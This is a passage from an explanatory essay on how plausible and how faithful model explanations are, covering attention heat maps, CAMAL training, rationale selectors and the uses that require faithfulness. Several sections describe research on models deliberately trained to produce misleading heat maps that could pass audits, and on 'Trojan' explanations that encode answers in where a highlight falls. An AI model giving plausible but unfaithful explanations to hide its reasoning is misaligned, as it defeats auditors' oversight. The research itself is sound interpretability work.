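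Human judges found the heat maps from Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated models more believable than those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. This suggests that a developer who wants to mislead people can choose a training method whose heat maps look more believable without being more faithful. The test doesn't show that manipulated heat maps are more convincing than ordinary attention, because both kinds came from manipulated models. Pruthi and colleagues also deliberately trained their models to produce misleading heat maps, so their work shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. That possibility is enough to rule out a believable heat map as evidence in an audit, where the developer may have a reason to hide something.

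Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, report a more encouraging result for image classifiers. They use "attention" for heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, and not for the weights of attention heads. Their datasets contain masks that outline the object in each picture, such as a flower or a dog. If $\alpha$ is the average heat inside the mask and $\beta$ the average heat outside it, training minimises

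$$
\text{classification error} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second term. The model is thus rewarded for heat on the object and penalised for heat elsewhere.

The evaluation of CAMAL covered six kinds of network on three datasets, and compared each network trained with CAMAL to the same network trained in the ordinary way. Overlap between the heat maps and the masks was between 2% and 14% with ordinary training and between 34% and 81% with CAMAL. Faithfulness was tested by removing pixels in order of heat and recording how quickly the model's confidence fell, then starting from a blank image and restoring pixels in the same order. Average confidence during removal, where lower is better, was 13.6% lower with CAMAL. During restoration, where higher is better, it was 6.4% higher. CAMAL also improved accuracy in most cases.

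The headline gain of more than 35% uses a different baseline, models trained towards regions that another network had selected. Ordinarily trained models are the fairer comparison, because those regions were often fragmentary or wrong, and for some networks training towards them produced less overlap with the masks than ordinary training did.

Plausibility and faithfulness both improved here, though plausibility improved far more. Some improvement in both is to be expected. The outlined object contains real evidence about the answer, so a model that learns to rely on it will have a more sensible and more accurate heat map. But the removal test may also favour any map that covers the whole object, because almost any classifier will lose confidence once the flower is blank, whatever it originally relied on. Hundal and colleagues could check this by removing the outlined objects from the ordinary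 models' inputs. If confidence falls just as fast, much of the gain comes from the shape of the map. Removing random regions of the same size and shape would be another useful control, especially since the test replaces removed pixels with zeros, which creates unfamiliar images.

### An explanation that is accurate but misunderstood

Some researchers argue that faithfulness is not enough because people also have to understand an explanation as intended. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this argument in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They consider models with two parts, a selector that picks some words from the text and a predictor that produces the answer from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

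Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways such a highlight can still mislead. One is what they call a Trojan explanation, in which the selector predicts the answer and encodes it in the position of the highlight. For instance, it could select words at the beginning of positive reviews and at the end of negative ones. The predictor can then rely on the position alone, while people who see the highlight assume the meaning of the words mattered.

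To see whether this was possible in practice, they tried to predict the decisions of three existing models from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews from IMDb, where guessing would be right half the time, their predictions were right 69.1% of the time for one model and 54.2% for another. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used position. Reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places, in which case a selector that simply picked the relevant words would also make the decisions predictable from position.

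In the other case, the selector makes the decision for a reason that it leaves out of the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its developers have also trained it to select the kind of words people mark. It selects "disappointed", and the predictor outputs a negative verdict. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive, but nobody could guess that from the highlight. The explanation is misleading because the selector was trained on human marks.

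Research into how people explain behaviour separates causal attribution from social attribution. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to a decision, and corresponds to faithfulness. Social attribution is the purpose or kind of reasoning that people read into that chain. Someone who sees a highlight may take it for a summary that the model made before deciding, or for evidence that the model found afterwards to support its decision. An explanation is aligned if the model works the way people assume it does.

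Jacovi and Goldberg regard training explanations for plausibility as an ethical problem, because a person who consults an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They propose instead to let the predictor decide from the full text, then select words meant to lead it to the same decision on their own, and check that they do. The selected words are then certain to be sufficient for the decision, and people can safely read them as supporting evidence. They may still be unnecessary, because other words could support the same decision.

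Researchers have to ask people what they take an explanation to mean, but people's answers can't show whether it is true of the model. For example, a researcher could show a heat map to 50 users and ask what they expect to happen to the output if the darkest word is removed. If most of them expect it to change, that is the claim to test, even if the designer of the heat map intended something else. The researcher can then test it by removing the word and running the model again.

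### Prediction without causal faithfulness

People may also want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* argues that an explanation can do this even if it misdescribes the mechanism. The study trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. One rule the models could learn was to accept any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets. The other also required that no bracket close before it had opened. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one and make almost no mistakes. The rules disagree about sequences such as "())(", which appeared only in the final test.

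Some attention heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is the information the nesting rule needs. The researchers used only ordinary sequences to identify the models with such heads, and those models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new sequences. The obvious explanation is that the heads carry out the rule.

To test it, the researchers replaced the heads' attention patterns with equal weights. Some heads had always attended more to the positions where the nesting had gone wrong, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the replacement. A much more common type of head had attended to those positions only when the last bracket was one of them. Models with this type followed the rule better after the replacement, so these heads predicted the rule but made the models follow it less well. Replacing the patterns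 of one head at a time gave the same result.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", were more likely to form questions correctly from new kinds of sentence. Removing the head's attention pattern made almost no difference.

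The results support the claim that an internal pattern can be a useful sign of a model's behaviour without causing it. To establish that the pattern and the behaviour went together, the researchers needed dozens or hundreds of models, as well as tasks simple enough that they knew which rules to look for. Nobody has a comparable set of large commercial models. The pattern is also no guide to changing a model, since strengthening the common type of head to encourage correct nesting would probably have made the nesting worse.

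The study also shows that causal tests can mislead when they use only familiar inputs. Replacing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary sequences could have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

### Which uses need faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses of a highlight: disputing a decision, debugging a model and getting advice from it. The table lists some others.

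| Use | Does the explanation have to be faithful? | What people have to be able to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing a fault | Yes | Only the developer has to understand it |
| Checking whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic | Yes | Derive a test from it, such as swapping a pronoun |
| Deciding when to accept a model's advice | No | Make better decisions than with a confidence score |
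| Forecasting behaviour on new inputs | No | Make correct predictions on inputs they haven't seen |
| Learning about the subject, such as why a sum comes to 6 | No, but it has to be true of the subject | Solve similar problems afterwards |
| Telling people why a model refused them a loan, so that they can dispute it | Yes | Understand it as intended and know what to challenge |

Even when an explanation doesn't need to be faithful, the developer should not present it as the model's reasons. A doctor who treats tidy highlights as a sign that the model's recommendation is reliable may make better decisions, but will be misled if they use those highlights to tell the hospital why the model recommended a drug. The sign can also fail without warning when the patient population changes, because nothing ties it to the model's computation.

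If an explanation must be both plausible and faithful, each quality needs a separate test. Shailya and colleagues combine the two into one trust score, the harmonic mean of the plausibility and faithfulness scores. In their example, the explanation for an answer about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness, giving a trust score of 0.61. An explanation with the scores reversed would also get 0.61, but it would be an awkward but fairly accurate account of the model, while theirs is a convincing account that may well be wrong. A hospital could tell the two apart by setting a minimum for each score.
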